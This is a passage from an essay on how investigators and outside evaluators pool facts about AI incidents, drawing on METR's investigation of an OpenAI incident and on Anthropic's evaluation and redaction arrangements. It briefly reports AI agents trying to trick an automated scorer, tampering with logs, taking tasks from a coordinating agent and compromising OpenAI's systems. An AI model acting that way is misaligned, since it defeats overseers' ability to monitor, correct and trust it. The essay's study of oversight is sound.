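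Asking the AI to flag anything remotely suspicious would raise the chance of catching a rare event, but it would also produce more false alarms. If the AI wrongly flags 1% of 1,300 transcripts, people have to read 13 false alarms to find one real event. Random sampling is also an unreliable way to find rare events. METR sampled 30 agents' records to estimate how often agents had received tasks that traced back to one coordinating agent, and found nine that had. A sample of that size gives a fair estimate of how often something common happens, but it has only about a 2% chance of including any particular one of 1,300 transcripts.

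METR sensibly dealt with some of the AI's errors by making less precise claims. The software that sorted messages into categories often confused attempts to trick the automated scorer with attempts to tamper with logs, so the researchers combined the two categories in their chart.

Some important facts were missing from the agents' records. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, but according to METR, OpenAI had not set up that check. A reader who relied on the transcripts alone could easily have mistaken the agents' belief for fact. METR also doesn't know why so many agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. Somebody who ran those experiments might know, but an AI couldn't work it out from the transcripts if nobody had recorded the reason.

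The investigators had planned a single two-day stay, but they learned more by returning. After their first report to OpenAI, they went back for two days to clarify how OpenAI had put the data together and to run more experiments. In their second report, they noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. They learned only on this third stay that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was part of an agent's name. If they had finished on schedule, that mistake might have gone into the public report.

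The laboratory tasks leave out this kind of pooling. Participants in those experiments can't ask for more facts, whereas investigators can request what seems to be missing. An AI might help by listing terms it can't explain and gaps in the logs, so that people know what to ask the witnesses. It would probably be wise to interview the witnesses before showing them the AI's account. Chen, Gao and Liang found that people made less use of their own knowledge after reading an AI's reasoning, and a witness might similarly leave out details that don't fit a persuasive summary.

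More than one group investigated the incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company also used outside advisers, including the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. METR's work informed OpenAI's report, but METR did not see the report before publication and had no remit to check it. This separation had the advantage that METR could not simply adopt OpenAI's explanation, but it also meant that METR could not point out anything in OpenAI's account that METR's own evidence contradicted.

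METR's agreed scope also excluded earlier incidents from training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, how OpenAI investigated, and what it planned to fix. Other people may have covered those subjects. But if a fact from training and a fact from the attack make sense only together, someone has to be allowed to look at both.

### Barriers that a facilitator can't remove

So far the main difficulty has been getting people to notice, mention and believe facts, but sometimes they aren't allowed to mention them. Córdova and colleagues cite the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, which found that different American agencies had clues to the plot, but a culture of restricting information kept any of them from seeing the whole picture. The commission called "the human or systemic resistance to sharing information" the biggest obstacle to connecting the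 clues.

A facilitator can remind a colleague of something they forgot, but it can't help much when a rule forbids the colleague to speak or when someone withholds a fact on purpose. In the hypothetical incident review, the facilitator could remind the security analyst about the extra password but couldn't authorize her to discuss a customer's confidential data.

AI companies have reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of training. In October 2026, Anthropic therefore began giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. It wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

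EconoTimes reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and internal tools, much as resident bank examiners work inside banks. This should help with the first step of pooling, because evaluators who can search for themselves depend less on staff realising that a fact matters and volunteering it. They still need to talk to staff to learn what to search for.

Anthropic also uses two other outside evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. If they and METR study different things, each will learn facts the others lack, and how freely they can share their findings may matter as much as how much each can see.

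Facts that reach the evaluator must also reach everyone else who has to judge the company, including the public. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within them. Three pieces of METR's 2026 work, one on OpenAI and two on Anthropic, show how such powers worked in practice.

| Work | What the evaluators saw | What the company could remove | What it removed |
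|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, August | Agents' messages and transcripts, and answers from OpenAI's staff | Any non-public information | Word-for-word excerpts of agents' reasoning beyond the first 30, some numbers and an agent's full name, among other details |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Any part of the review, or all of it | Nothing |
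| Assessment of AI research speed, November | A private Risk Report and extensive other internal data | Any non-public information | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

The company had the most power over the October review but removed nothing from it. It removed the most from the November assessment, for which it had shared far more. A company that shows evaluators only a finished document has less to redact, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open it has been. The November assessment describes a broader right to redact than EconoTimes's account does, so the terms may vary between projects.

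In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but only some of the evidence behind them. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious reason, because publishing such details might increase the risks that METR is there to assess. But it leaves readers in a similar position to panel members who exchange scores without reasons. The evaluators add that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have interpreted it differently if they had been able to see it.

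METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that some facts are missing, even though they can't see them. By contrast, members of a group with a hidden profile usually don't know what their colleagues have left out.

**Fear of reprisal.** People may also withhold facts they are allowed to share because they are unsure of the rules or fear the consequences. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a case in which the two sides disagree about what happened. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling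 sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the reason for his dismissal was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

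The published accounts don't establish who is right, and the letter describes a fear without measuring whether staff share less. If OpenAI's account is correct, employees have learned that they can lose their jobs for a mistake in handling information. If the researchers' account is correct, they can also lose them over conversations they consider part of their work. Either way, someone who isn't sure what they may tell an outside assessor has a strong reason to say less. A written list of what staff may share, agreed before the assessors arrive, would probably help more than an AI that reminds people to speak up.

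Evaluators feel some of this pressure too, although the company can't dismiss them. METR writes that it depends on good working relationships with AI developers. During the Hugging Face investigation, its researchers knew that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment for the work, so the pressure came from the need for future access.

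A junior engineer may hesitate to contradict the director who approved a release. An AI could make disagreeing easier by presenting the relevant evidence, as the ventilator may have done for the better intensive-care teams. But an AI that records everything each person says could make the engineer more cautious, particularly if the director can read the record.

Letting people submit facts anonymously would offer some protection, but colleagues may find anonymous facts less credible, as Dennis suspected. An anonymous note that cites a particular line in a log would avoid much of this problem, because colleagues could check the line themselves.
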